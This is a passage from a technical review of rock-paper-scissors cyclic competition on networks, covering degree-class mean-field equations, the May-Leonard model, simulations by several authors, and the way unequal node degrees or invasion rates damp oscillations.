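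The links between degree-4 and degree-8 nodes keep the two classes oscillating at the same frequency. A network containing only nodes of degree 4 would oscillate at 2.31 radians per time unit, and one containing only nodes of degree 8 at 4.62. In the mixed network, both classes oscillate at 3.74. The degree-8 class runs about a tenth of a cycle ahead of the degree-4 class, and its oscillations have 1.57 times the amplitude.

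This lag causes the damping. The shares in each class respond to the average shares among neighbours, which combine both classes. When the classes peak at different times, the peaks partly cancel in that average. The average then varies too little to sustain the swings in either class, so both swings shrink. They keep shrinking because the lag remains.

Masuda and Konno compare the degree classes to coupled oscillators with different natural frequencies. Such oscillators can suppress one another's motion if the coupling is strong enough and their frequencies differ enough. In rock-paper-scissors, even a small difference in degree has an effect, because nothing in a neutral cycle restores the amplitude of the oscillations once they shrink.

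They contrast this mechanism with the one that protects coexistence on lattices. Both stabilise coexistence by keeping parts of the population out of step. On lattices, these parts are distant patches at different stages of the cycle, whereas with unequal degrees they are fast and slow nodes, which occur side by side throughout the network.

### Simulations at a mean degree of 10

The equations describe an infinite population with average neighbours, so Masuda and Konno also simulated networks, most with 5,000 nodes and a mean degree of 10. They compared random regular, Erdős-Rényi and Barabási-Albert networks, networks with Gaussian degree distributions, and networks in which each node had one of two possible degrees.

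On every network except the random regular graph, the three strategies persisted with shares that fluctuated around one third. The fluctuations shrank as the spread of degrees grew. The Gaussian networks are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the spread of degrees.

Networks whose nodes each have one of two degrees provide a different check, because their degrees can be unequal without any extreme hubs. The stability result predicts that this inequality is enough to cause damping. A power-law distribution strengthens the damping but is not necessary for it.

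Masuda and Konno measured survival directly on networks of 200 nodes. They ran each case 1,000 times and plotted the fraction of runs in which all three strategies were still present. This fraction fell more slowly on networks with more unequal degrees. If damping balances random disturbances, typical fluctuations in a network of N nodes are proportional to 1/√N, so they are about five times as large with 200 nodes as with 5,000.

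One caption in their paper gives the standard deviation of the degrees in the Barabási-Albert network as 157.8. This is almost certainly the variance, which would make the standard deviation 12.6. For 5,000 nodes and five links per new node, the growth rule implies a mean squared degree of about 268. Subtracting the squared mean leaves an expected variance of about 168, and a single random network could easily have a variance of 157.8. Preferential attachment would not produce a standard deviation of 157.8, which would require something like five nodes linked to every other node and no links among the rest, about as unequal as a network with this mean degree can be.

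The correction doesn't change how the networks rank. The random regular graph has a standard deviation of zero, the Erdős-Rényi graph has one of about 3.2, and the Barabási-Albert network has one about four times that. But a plot of stability against standard deviation that used the printed value would place the Barabási-Albert network more than ten times too far along the axis.

Schütt and Claussen, who use payoff-dependent copying instead of fixed invasion rates, also attribute longer coexistence mainly to degree heterogeneity.

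### What the degree-class approximation ignores

The equations predict neutral loops even on the random regular graphs where Szolnoki and Szabó saw one strategy take over, so they leave out something that pushes the population outwards. On the heterogeneous networks in Masuda and Konno's simulations, the damping from unequal speeds is evidently strong enough to overcome this push. The calculated shrinkage per cycle is therefore the effect of unequal degrees alone, not a forecast for an actual network.

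*Multistate dynamical processes on networks* (Fennell and Gleeson, 2017) sets out the assumptions behind this kind of approximation. The approximation treats the strategies of any two nodes as independent, even if the nodes are neighbours, although invasion makes neighbours' strategies more alike.

The approximation also assumes a very large network that is random apart from its degree distribution. Such a network has practically no triangles, and the degrees of neighbours are unrelated. Real networks often have many triangles, and in some of them hubs are linked mainly to other hubs. If nodes are linked mostly to others of similar speed, the coupling between classes is weaker, and k p(k)/m no longer gives the correct share of neighbours with degree k.

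More accurate methods exist, but they need many more equations. Fennell and Gleeson describe three levels of detail. The simplest level, which Masuda and Konno use, follows the share of each strategy in each degree class. The pair approximation is the middle level. The most detailed one, the approximate master equation, separates nodes by how many neighbours of each strategy they have. For three strategies and degrees of 4 and 8, these methods need 6, 24 and 180 equations respectively. (Some are redundant because shares add up to one.)

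The extra detail matters more for some processes than for others. In Fennell and Gleeson's model of two diseases that help each other spread, the simplest method predicts the final level of infection quite accurately, but is less accurate about how the infection reaches that level. They warn that it can fail completely for other processes. For rock-paper-scissors, even the pair approximation fails on some networks with equal degrees, so the stability result for unequal degrees needs support from simulations.

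### A later test with the same kind of invasion

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide such support in *Contrasting effects of dispersal network heterogeneity on ecosystem stability in rock-paper-scissors games*. Their networks have 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4, less than half that of Masuda and Konno's networks. At each step they pick two linked individuals at random, and the winner's offspring replaces the loser. If every link is equally likely to be picked, this is Masuda and Konno's rule in discrete steps. If they instead pick a node and then one of its neighbours, the differences in speed are smaller but remain.

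They compare a lattice, a randomly connected network, an exponential network and a scale-free network. The exponential network grows like a Barabási-Albert network, except that new nodes are no more likely to link to well-connected nodes than to others. At a mean degree of 4, these growth rules imply that the standard deviation of the number of neighbours is about 2.4 in the exponential network and 6.6 in the scale-free one.

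All three species survived on all four networks for the full 1,000 generations of 10,000 steps each. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the size of the fluctuations relative to the mean, using 20 generated networks of each type. The fluctuations were generally smaller on networks with more unequal degrees. They also shrank as the number of nodes increased, following a straight line on logarithmic axes. One would expect a straight line if damping balances random disturbances.

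The comparison does not include a random regular graph, so the randomly connected network differs from the lattice in both the distances between nodes and their degrees. In earlier results, rewiring a square lattice without changing its degrees produced very wide oscillations. If random links had the same effect here and unequal degrees had none, the randomly connected network would fluctuate far more than the lattice, but it fluctuates less. Even a modest spread of degrees therefore seems to outweigh the synchronising effect of random links.

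Guo and colleagues attribute the result to how often each node competes. Well-connected nodes compete more and so change hands often, which limits the growth of single-species groups around hubs. Guo and colleagues argue that common species therefore do worse and rare ones better. Like Masuda and Konno's explanation, this one starts from well-connected nodes changing faster, but it does not involve a lag between degree classes. The degree-class equations support the lag explanation more directly, because they predict damping without including groups around hubs.

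### The effect disappears when all nodes change equally often

Guo and colleagues also tried a rule that removes the inequality in speed. At each step a random individual dies, regardless of its degree. Two of its neighbours, randomly chosen, compete for the vacant site, and the winner's offspring fills it immediately. They suggest that this rule suits plants whose seedlings compete for gaps, and that direct replacement suits animals that fight over territory.

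The results were reversed, with all three species surviving on the lattice but a single species eventually taking over on each of the other networks. The first extinction generally came sooner on networks with more unequal degrees. Larger networks took longer to lose a species, especially when their degrees were more equal.

The degree-class method shows why the damping is missing. Rock fills a vacancy if both competitors are rock, or if one is rock and the other scissors. For any node with at least two neighbours, this gives

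dx_k/dt = X² + 2XZ − x_k.

The degree k appears on the right-hand side only as a label, so all degree classes are drawn towards the same value at the same speed and the differences between them fade. The equation then becomes dX/dt = X(Z − Y), the neutral equation of the well-mixed population. Unequal degrees therefore provide no damping under this rule, however large the hubs are.

Hubs do increase the effect of chance. A hub that changes species alters the neighbourhoods of many nodes at once, so a few random events can shift the whole population. In the degree-class approximation, the random drift is multiplied by

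1 + (σ/m)²,

and the time to extinction is divided by roughly the same number. The relative spread of degrees that stabilises coexistence under one rule thus shortens it under the other.

The most recent simulations, by Guo and Zhang (2025) in *Dispersal network heterogeneity affects ecosystem stability in rock-paper-scissors tournaments*, give a rough check on this estimate. They use the same rule of random death followed by competition between two neighbours. Their networks have 16 large patches, each containing a smaller network of 1,024 sites with a mean degree of 4. Colonists come from outside the smaller network with a probability of about one in a thousand. The table compares the approximate extinction times in sample runs with the estimate for a network of 1,024 nodes.

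| Network | Generations until one species was left | Relative to the regular network | Estimate from 1/(1 + (σ/m)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,300 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1,100 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | 800 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Scale-free | 500 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The agreement is good for such a simple estimate, although it may be partly luck. The calculation ignores the division into patches and any correlation between neighbours, and the times are rounded values from single runs. Guo and Zhang repeated the experiment on 100 networks of each type and found the same order. Their regular network also lost species, unlike the larger lattice in the 2022 study.

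In another set of runs, each species dispersed on its own network, with the same kind of degree distribution but different links. A hub for one species could therefore be poorly connected for another, so no site gave every species the same advantage. Two species died out on the regular networks after about 500 generations, but all three survived on the random, exponential and scale-free ones. The fluctuations were smallest on the scale-free networks. This stabilising effect of heterogeneity cannot be the one that Masuda and Konno describe, because all sites still change equally often.

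## Cyclic competition with deaths and empty sites

When invasion rates are fixed, the well-mixed equilibrium is neutrally stable, so even slight damping from unequal degrees stabilises coexistence. Masuda and Konno suspected that this neutral balance might be a special case, so they also studied a 1975 model by Robert May and Warren Leonard. In that model, sites can be empty and a well-mixed population spirals away from equal shares, so a network can stabilise coexistence only if it damps these oscillations strongly enough to stop them growing.

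### The May-Leonard model

Let x, y and z be the fractions of sites held by rock, paper and scissors. They need not add up to one, because the remaining sites are empty. In a well-mixed population,

dx/dt = x(1 − x − βy − αz)

dy/dt = y(1 − y − βz − αx)

dz/dt = z(1 − z − βx − αy)

Each strategy grows at a rate of 1 when it is alone and rare. Competition slows this growth with a strength of 1 from its own kind, β from the strategy that beats it, and α from the strategy it beats. Cyclic dominance requires α below 1 and β above 1.

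All three strategies are in equilibrium when each holds a fraction 1/(1 + α + β) of the sites. According to *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026), this equilibrium is stable if α + β is below 2, but if the sum is above 2, a disturbance makes the population oscillate with growing amplitude. At exactly 2, the empty sites fill up and the population follows neutral loops, as in the zero-sum game.

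Masuda and Konno use α = 2/3 and β = 2. With these values, each strategy holds 3/11 of the sites at equilibrium and the other 2/11 are empty. In a well-mixed population, a small disturbance from this equilibrium grows about sixfold in each cycle.

### Ever closer to a single strategy

The growing oscillations approach a heteroclinic cycle, a loop of paths from one single-species state to the next, rather than settling into a cycle of fixed size. Each state is unstable because the strategy that beats the dominant one can invade.

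Suppose rock holds nearly all the sites. Paper then grows at a rate of 1 − α = 1/3, while scissors shrink at a rate of β − 1 = 1. If rock stays dominant for a time T, scissors fall to about e^(−T) of the sites. Once paper takes over, scissors grow at a rate of only 1/3, so they need about 3T to become common again. Each strategy therefore dominates for about three times as long as the one before it.

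If rock dominates for 5 time units, scissors fall to about 0.7%. Paper then dominates for about 15 time units, during which rock falls to about 3 in 10 million, less than one individual in a population of a million. For other parameters, each period of dominance lasts (β − 1)/(1 − α) times as long as the one before, a ratio that exceeds 1 exactly when α + β exceeds 2.

May and Leonard called this behaviour biological "nonsense", because a real population cannot contain a fraction of an animal. Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, simulated the model with whole individuals. They set α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, only just past the stability limit, and started with 10, 10 and 13 individuals. Two species soon died out. The last species survived forever unless individuals could also die without competition, in which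 case it later died out too.

### The model on a network

In Masuda and Konno's network version, every event depends on a neighbour. A strategy spreads into an empty node at rate 1 for each neighbour that plays it. A paper node kills each neighbouring rock node at rate β − 1, and the other two pairs follow the same rule. The killer's strategy takes over the node at once with probability (1 − α)/(β − 1); otherwise the node becomes empty. For α = 2/3 and β = 2, the kill rate is 1 and the takeover probability is 1/3.

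With the degree-class method used for fixed invasion rates, the share of rock among nodes of degree k changes as

dx_k/dt = k[e_k X + (1 − α) z_k X − (β − 1) x_k Y],

where e_k is the share of empty nodes in the class, and X and Y are the probabilities that a random neighbour plays rock or paper. The factor k multiplies everything, so once again the equilibrium shares are the same in every degree class and only the speeds differ.

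If individuals also died at a rate independent of their neighbours, poorly connected nodes would be empty more often than well-connected ones, because their occupants would die just as often but fewer neighbours could recolonise them. Masuda and Konno's results apply only if such deaths are rare enough to ignore.

### The equation for two degrees

Suppose a fraction p of the nodes have degree k₁ and the rest are hubs with a larger degree k₂. With three strategies in two degree classes, a small disturbance has six variables. Because the strategies are interchangeable, the problem splits into three smaller ones, each with two variables. In one of them, all three strategies rise and fall together, and this disturbance always dies out. (Masuda and Konno apply their general equation here too, although its last term is then wrong. The correct roots are −(α + β + 1)k₁ and −(α + β + 1)k₂, which are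 both negative, so their conclusion stands.)

In the other two, the strategies follow one another a third of a cycle apart. These two are mirror images, so it is enough to solve

x² + [(β + αω + ω²)(k₁ + k₂) − (β − 1)(1 − ω²)K] x + (α² + β² − αβ − α − β + 1) ω² k₁k₂ = 0.

Here x is the unknown growth rate, no longer the share of rock. K is the mean degree of a random neighbour, which equals the mean of the squared degree divided by the mean degree, and ω is e^(2πi/3), a third of a turn in the complex plane. Disturbances grow if either root has a positive real part.

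Masuda and Konno leave out a common factor of 1/(α + β + 1). It slows all the rates equally, so it doesn't affect whether the equilibrium is stable. For α = 2/3 and β = 2, the factor is 3/11, and the table gives the larger real part with and without it. Both columns are for a mean degree of 1, and the rates increase in proportion to the mean degree.

| Network | Share of a random node's neighbours that are hubs | Root of the equation | Growth rate with the factor 3/11 | Size of a disturbance after one cycle |
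|---|---|---|---|---|
| All degrees equal | no hubs | +0.333 | +0.091 | 6.1 |
| 90% of nodes with a tenth of the hubs' degree | 53% | −0.600 | −0.164 | 0.01 |
| 90% of nodes with a fiftieth of the hubs' degree | 85% | +0.945 | +0.258 | 2.0 |

At a mean degree of 10, the hubs in the stable network would have about 53 neighbours, and the other nodes would have about 5.3 on average. In the more unequal network, the hubs would have about 85 and the other nodes about 1.7 on average.

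Disturbances grow fastest per unit of time in the network with the most unequal degrees, partly because its hubs change so often. Per cycle, disturbances only double in that network, whereas they increase sixfold when all degrees are equal.

### Why hubs can have too many neighbours

Coexistence is stable only within a limited range of degree ratios. In the equation, if 10% of the nodes are hubs, they must have between about 5 and 29 times as many neighbours as the other nodes. A stable range also exists with 20% hubs, but not with 30%. Masuda and Konno likewise find no stable coexistence at any degree ratio when more than half of the nodes are hubs.

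The lower limit exists because damping has to outweigh the growth of the oscillations. In the network where half the nodes have degree 4 and half have degree 8, a disturbance shrinks by almost half each cycle under fixed invasion rates. In the May-Leonard model on the same network, it grows more than fourfold each cycle, only somewhat less than when all nodes have the same degree.

The upper limit depends on who the hubs' neighbours are. When hubs are much faster than other nodes, the slow nodes barely change during one of the hubs' cycles. They act as a steady background that pulls the hubs back towards equal shares. The other hubs do the opposite, because they oscillate in step and reinforce one another. If h is the share of a hub's neighbours that are hubs, a disturbance among the hubs grows when

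h > (2β − α − 1)/(3(β − 1)),

which is 7/9, or 78%, for α = 2/3 and β = 2. This share is 53% in the stable network in the table and 85% in the more unequal one. Masuda and Konno explain the limit in similar terms. If the other nodes have very few links, they are practically isolated, and the hubs behave like a homogeneous network of their own. Too many hubs have the same effect, because the remaining nodes then have little influence.

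When α + β = 2, the threshold for h is 100%, so the upper limit disappears. This agrees with the earlier result that any two different degrees stabilise the game with fixed invasion rates. As α + β rises above 2, the window narrows. In the most common version of the model, a killed individual always leaves an empty site. *Co-existence in the two-dimensional May-Leonard model with random rates* (2011) points out that this version has α = 1 and β equal to 1 plus the ratio of the killing rate to the reproduction rate, so β is 2 when the two rates are equal. With 10% hubs, the window then shrinks to hubs with about 10 to 13 times as many neighbours as the rest.

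### Simulations of the May-Leonard model

Masuda and Konno simulated the model on networks with 5,000 nodes and a mean degree of 10, again with α = 2/3 and β = 2. They started without empty sites and gave one strategy half the nodes and the other two a quarter each. One strategy soon took over both the random regular graph and the Erdős-Rényi graph, although it took longer on the latter. All three survived on the Barabási-Albert network and on two-degree networks inside the stable window, but not on networks with Gaussian degrees. Among the networks that kept all three strategies, those with more unequal degrees generally had smaller fluctuations.

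The degree-class equations account for most of these outcomes. When the standard deviation of the degree, σ, is small compared with the mean m, the root for a mean degree of 1 is roughly

0.33 − 0.39(σ/m)².

Stability therefore requires the number of neighbours to have a standard deviation of about nine tenths of the mean. In the Erdős-Rényi graph it is only about a third of the mean, and solving the equations for the full Poisson distribution gives +0.30. A disturbance there grows 4.6-fold per cycle instead of 6.1-fold, which explains the longer transient. Gaussian networks cannot reach the required spread unless the distribution is distorted, because about one node in seven would need a negative number of neighbours.

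The Barabási-Albert network is close to the limit. The equations give about −0.03 for a very large one, and the value for a network of 5,000 nodes is even closer to zero because it lacks the largest hubs. With α = 1 and β = 2, they give about +0.4, compared with +0.5 for equal degrees. Coexistence on scale-free networks therefore seems to depend on how strongly the oscillations grow. Masuda and Konno's simulations do not test this because they use only one pair of α and β values.

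### Shortcuts and the shape of the network

Most other work on the May-Leonard model uses lattices, where the strategies form rotating spirals. Individuals can usually swap places with their neighbours, and mobility is the rate of swapping relative to the number of sites. Higher mobility makes the spirals larger. Above a critical mobility, they outgrow the lattice and only one strategy survives.

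In *Four-state rock-paper-scissors games in constrained Newman-Watts networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2009) added random long-range links to a square lattice without removing existing ones. Adding 2% more links lowered the critical mobility from about 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. The true difference may be larger, because the lattice without extra links had much longer to lose its species. More links, or longer ones, also enlarged the spirals until two species died out.

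The added links make the degrees slightly unequal, but not enough to offset the synchronising effect of the shortcuts. At 2%, about 92% of the nodes still have exactly four neighbours, and the standard deviation of the degree is only about 7% of the mean, far below the 90% that the degree-class equations require.

Networks can also differ in how much mobility they tolerate when their degrees are no more unequal. Lowell (2021), in *Graph topology determines coexistence in the rock-paper-scissors system*, joined the edges of a square lattice in different ways to form a torus, a sphere and a Klein bottle (a closed surface with only one side). These surfaces look the same from almost any site but differ in their overall shape. The critical mobility was about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ on the torus and the Klein bottle and 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ on the sphere. (Lowell defines the rates differently, so these values are not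 comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.)

The difference comes from a pattern of three parallel bands that follow one another round the surface. The pattern is very stable and contains no spirals, but Lowell proves that it cannot form on a sphere. Without the runs in which it appeared, the critical mobility on the torus was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, slightly lower than on the sphere. Comparing networks with different degrees could therefore be misleading if the networks also allow different patterns.

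### Deaths that do not depend on neighbours

Unequal degrees do not damp oscillations when individuals die at random and two neighbours compete for each vacant site. Calleja-Solanas, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Structured interactions as a stabilizing mechanism for competitive ecological communities*, used this rule with three species, each of which usually but not always beats the next in the cycle. On Erdős-Rényi graphs, the species' abundances oscillated widely at every mean degree they tested.

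They also placed nodes at random in a square and linked all pairs within a certain distance. The number of neighbours varies in such a network much as in an Erdős-Rényi graph, but all the neighbours are close by. With 10,000 nodes and about 28 neighbours each, the species' shares stayed near equilibrium. The oscillations returned when a longer linking distance raised the mean degree to somewhere between 50 and 100. Lattices with equal degrees showed a similar transition in the same range. Under this rule, short links stabilise coexistence whether or not the degrees are equal, because each species can form patches and competition occurs only at their borders.

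## Unequal invasion rates on networks with equal degrees

A hub changes strategy more often than other nodes and also belongs to more neighbourhoods. Simulations on heterogeneous networks cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Szolnoki and Perc vary only how fast sites change strategy, using the rewired square lattices of Szabó and colleagues, in which a fraction Q of the links is random but every site has exactly four neighbours. If unequal speeds damp the oscillations, as Masuda and Konno argue, the damping should also occur on these networks without hubs.

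### Three ways to vary the invasion rates

Szolnoki and Perc let some of the predators' invasion attempts fail and compare three rules for the probability of success.

- Species rates: the three kinds of invasion succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 1 everywhere on the network.
- Redrawn rates: each encounter gets a new random probability between 0 and 1.
- Fixed site rates: each site j has its own probability w of falling to a predator next to it. The simulation draws w once, before the start, and applies it whichever strategy holds the site.

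Only fixed site rates remove the global oscillation. With them, the area of the limit cycle stays at zero for every Q, even on the random regular graph, whether w is spread evenly between 0 and 1 or equals 0.1 at half the sites and 1 at the rest. With species rates or redrawn rates, the oscillation starts at about the same Q as when every invasion succeeds, and the area again rises almost to its maximum.

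In sample runs with a million sites and Q = 0.15, a population with redrawn rates approached the same limit cycle from inside and from outside. With fixed site rates, the shares settled at one third each, even from a very unequal start.

### Why the differences have to be permanent

The result for redrawn rates follows from the rule. When the success probability is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each attempt, attempts succeed half the time, independently of earlier ones. This is equivalent to tossing a coin before every invasion, so the game runs at half speed but the limit cycle cannot change. One attempt to invade a site may fail and the next succeed, and in the long run all sites change equally often.

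Species rates do not produce permanently slow sites either. A site is hard to invade only while a particular strategy holds it, and every site passes through all three strategies, so a full cycle takes equally long everywhere on average. He, Mobilia and Täuber (2010), in *Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Models with Inhomogeneous Reaction Rates*, give the eigenvalues for a well-mixed population in which the three invasions have rates a, b and c:

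±i √(abc/(a + b + c)).

The real part of the eigenvalues is zero for any choice of rates, so the equilibrium remains neutrally stable and the cycles are not damped. Rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 move the equilibrium shares to 25%, 33% and 42% and make each cycle about 29% longer.

Slowing one strategy everywhere can even put another at risk of extinction. *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2020) studies games in which players tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs, but players of one strategy are reluctant to change. One game has cooperators, defectors and loners, who stay out and take a fixed payoff. When cooperators were reluctant to change, they became rarer, and defectors, who beat them, became more common. When the cooperators were very reluctant, the loners died out.

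A site with a fixed w of 0.1, by contrast, is ten times as hard to invade as a site with w = 1, in every cycle and for every strategy. It therefore keeps lagging behind the others. Let x_w, y_w and z_w be the shares of rock, paper and scissors among sites with success probability w. In time units of one contest per site, the mean-field approximation gives

dx_w/dt = w(z_w X − x_w Y),

where X and Y are the shares of rock and paper among all sites. This is Masuda and Konno's equation with w in place of the degree k, except that X and Y are now plain averages, because all sites are neighbours equally often. The lag between slow and fast sites damps the cycle, just as the lag between degree classes does.

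### How few slow sites are enough

Szolnoki and Perc also set w to 0.1 at a few sites and 1 at the rest, then gradually raised the number of slow sites. At Q = 0.5, having fewer than 5% slow sites was enough to remove the oscillation completely. The same was true when half of all attempts used temporary random links (P = 0.5), where one strategy would take over without slow sites.

They then made 10% of the sites slow and lowered w there step by step. Small reductions had hardly any effect. The oscillation persisted until w was well below 0.7 with temporary links and well below 0.4 with permanent links. The table compares these results with the damping that follows from the mean-field equation.

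| Success probability w | Size of a disturbance after one cycle | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at all sites | 1.00 | oscillation at Q = 0.5, takeover at P = 0.5 |
| 0.7 at 10% of sites, 1 elsewhere | 0.94 | oscillation at Q = 0.5 and P = 0.5 |
| 0.4 at 10% of sites, 1 elsewhere | 0.76 | oscillation at Q = 0.5 |
| 0.1 at 5% of sites, 1 elsewhere | 0.78 | no oscillation at Q = 0.5 or P = 0.5 |
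| evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.09 | no oscillation at any Q |
| 0.1 at half the sites, 1 elsewhere | 0.03 | no oscillation at any Q |

The damping has to outweigh the network's own outward push, which the mean-field equation leaves out. For permanent links at Q = 0.5, both experiments suggest that the damping must shrink a disturbance by very roughly a quarter per cycle. The approximation cannot be exact, since in the simulations a disturbance disappears when the damping shrinks it to 0.78 of its size per cycle but not when the damping shrinks it to 0.76.

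Temporary links need a smaller reduction, even though they are the more dangerous kind when all sites are equal, because the threshold depends on how fast small oscillations grow, not on how large they eventually become. The pair approximation of Szabó and colleagues predicts that the outward spiral slows as P rises and stops at P = 1. At P = 0.5, the growth is probably slow, but it continues until one strategy takes over unless something opposes it. A little damping is enough to prevent the takeover.

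In the limiting case, slow sites never change. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Zealots tame oscillations in the spatial rock-paper-scissors game*, call such individuals zealots and divide them equally among the three strategies. One zealot per thousand individuals prevented a takeover, and 5% removed practically all oscillation, whatever the values of Q and P. A strategy with zealots cannot die out, so the small size of the swings is more informative than the survival of all three strategies. In the mean-field equation, 5% zealots reduce a disturbance to 0.76 of its size per cycle, almost the same as 5% of sites with w = 0.1. Sites that are merely slow can still lose their strategy, so they are a stricter test of coexistence.

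### Mobile individuals and plain lattices

Mobility can also synchronise distant parts of a population. In the zealot model, neighbours swap places with probability σ, and otherwise the predator in the pair invades. On an unrewired lattice with no empty sites, even frequent swaps cause no global oscillation. But at σ = 0.9, rewiring 0.2% of the links is enough to start one, compared with 6.7% without swaps.

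Szolnoki and Perc tested fixed site rates under these conditions, with σ = 0.9 and Q = 0.05. Slow sites again removed the oscillation, although this required slightly more of them or a slightly larger reduction in w. The rates stay with the sites when individuals move, and a swap succeeds with a probability equal to the smaller w of the two sites. This test therefore isolates the effect of unequal invasion rates less well than the others, because slow sites also reduce mobility, which by itself would weaken the oscillation.

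Fixed site rates change little on a plain lattice because there is no global oscillation to remove. He and colleagues compared two lattices of 256 by 256 sites, one with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other with all rates set to 0.5. The shares of the three species behaved almost identically over time. Only the size of the patches differed markedly, as the distance over which sites resembled one another fell from about 3.3 to 2.6 lattice units. He and colleagues concluded that models of this kind can safely ignore environmental variation. Szolnoki and Perc's results show that this is no longer true once the lattice has enough random links.

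Permanent differences between sites do not always help maintain diversity. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, a slow site protects whichever strategy holds it, but habitats that give one species a local advantage tend to reduce diversity, according to *Pattern formations driven by cyclic interactions* (Szolnoki, de Oliveira and Bazeia, 2020).

### Unequal speeds without a network

Masuda (2008), in *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, models a well-mixed population with no network. Everyone meets opponents equally often, but some players are permanently quicker than others to copy a more successful strategy. For the zero-sum game with two groups, Masuda proves that the equilibrium is stable whenever the groups copy at different speeds.

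The simulations used 200 players, a population small enough for chance to matter. When all players had the same speed, one strategy took over after a few cycles. When speeds varied by up to 40% either side of the mean, the three strategies coexisted for much longer, and at 80% the swings in their numbers were even smaller. Masuda also tried a game in which a win adds 0.9 to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts 1, so the swings would grow even in an infinite population. In this game, a variation of 40% only delayed the takeover, but at 80% all three strategies usually survived.

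The proof assumes that players sometimes copy others who are doing no better than themselves. Without this copying, fast and slow players respond to the same payoff differences, and near the equilibrium the strategy shares in the two groups change in fixed proportion to each other. The swings are larger among fast players, but neither group lags behind the other, so small disturbances do not die out. Fixed invasion rates do not require this assumption, because predators keep replacing prey even at equilibrium and the lag always develops.

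Masuda's simulated players copy only those who are better off, so the simulations do not test the proof directly. The simulated oscillations shrank but did not disappear, and Masuda lists the different copying rule as one of several possible reasons.

In populations of 200 to 1,000, unequal speeds also did not stabilise some strongly lopsided cycles, including those in certain models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Masuda conjectures that one strategy becomes so rare in each cycle that chance eliminates it. Unequal speeds do not move the equilibrium away from the edge, so they cannot prevent this.

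### From slow sites to hubs

Permanent differences in invasion rates are therefore enough for damping, even without hubs. But hubs also influence more neighbours, whereas Szolnoki and Perc's sites differ only in how easily others invade them.

They report the same qualitative behaviour in a variant where the success of an invasion depends on the predator's site instead. Unequal speeds could still account for this result, because sites in the variant also change at different speeds. A site changes often if its four neighbours are vigorous and rarely if they are sluggish. Averaging over four neighbours roughly halves the relative spread of speeds but does not eliminate it, so the result does not clearly show that unequal influence also stabilises coexistence.

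The mean-field equations can separate the two roles of degree, which are setting a site's speed and setting how often it is a neighbour. The table gives the size of a disturbance after one cycle when half the sites have one speed and half have another. In the middle column, all sites are neighbours equally often, as in Szolnoki and Perc's model. In the last column, sites are neighbours in proportion to their speed, so faster sites are neighbours more often, as hubs are.

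| Relative speeds | Equal influence | Influence proportional to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The extra influence of the faster nodes hardly matters when differences in speed are small, but it removes most of the additional damping when they are large, because slow nodes are then too rarely neighbours of other nodes to hold the hubs back.

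For the same reason, the finding that making fewer than 5% of sites slow is enough does not apply to networks with unequal degrees. Slow sites in Szolnoki and Perc's model have as many neighbours as any other site. If 5% of the nodes in a network were slow because they had only a tenth as many neighbours as the rest, they would make up about 0.5% of a typical node's neighbours. A disturbance would then shrink by only 2 or 3% per cycle, instead of 22%.

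## Migration between three connected habitats

A node can also represent a habitat with many individuals, such as a pond or a wood, instead of a single individual. In *Heterogeneous network promotes species coexistence*, Nagatani, Ichinose and Tainaka (2018) study a metapopulation, a set of local populations that exchange migrants along the network's links. Individuals compete only within their own habitat.

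The main model has three habitats, the smallest number that allows habitats to have either equal or unequal numbers of routes. In a triangle, every habitat has two routes. In a line, the middle habitat has two and each end has one.

### Competition and random walks

Every individual leaves its habitat at a rate of 1 per unit of time and picks one of the available routes at random. Let r_i, p_i and s_i be the densities of rock, paper and scissors in habitat i, as fractions of the whole population, and k_i the number of routes from that habitat. Then

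dr_i/dt = Σ (r_j/k_j − r_i/k_i) + a r_i s_i − c p_i r_i

dp_i/dt = Σ (p_j/k_j − p_i/k_i) + c p_i r_i − b s_i p_i

ds_i/dt = Σ (s_j/k_j − s_i/k_i) + b s_i p_i − a r_i s_i

Each sum is over the habitats j that have a route to habitat i, and gives arrivals minus departures. The remaining terms represent the contests, with victory rates a for rock against scissors, b for scissors against paper and c for paper against rock.

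Contests do not change the number of individuals in a habitat, so migration alone determines how crowded each one becomes. On the line, everyone who leaves an end goes to the middle, while those who leave the middle split evenly between the two ends. Migration in the two directions balances when the middle holds half the population and each end holds a quarter. More generally, a random walk makes the density in each habitat proportional to its number of routes. On the triangle, every habitat has two routes, so each holds a third of the population.

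### Lasting cycles on the triangle, damped cycles on the line

Nagatani and colleagues solved the equations numerically with all victory rates equal to 1. They set every initial density to 0.1, except for rock in one habitat, which they set to 0.2.

On the triangle, the three habitats soon cycled in step and kept cycling without the cycles shrinking. The size of the cycles depended on the starting densities, as it does for the neutral cycles of a well-mixed population. Each cycle took three times as long as in a single habitat. The division into habitats is enough to explain this, because each habitat has a third of the total density, so each individual meets opponents a third as often. Nagatani and colleagues attribute the slower cycles to the random walk instead.

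On the line, the oscillations shrank, and the densities approached a stable equilibrium. Each strategy settled at 1/6 of the whole population in the middle habitat and 1/12 in each end habitat, so rock, paper and scissors were equally common within each habitat.

The outcome was the same when rock beat scissors at a rate of only 0.8. The triangle kept cycling and the line settled to equilibrium, although the equilibrium shares were now about 36% rock, 36% scissors and 29% paper. Paper, rather than rock, becomes rarer because its share depends on how fast rock beats scissors.

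Nagatani and colleagues also report lasting cycles for two connected habitats, where each habitat has one route. They report stable coexistence for a star of four habitats, where a central habitat has routes to the other three.

### How strong the damping is

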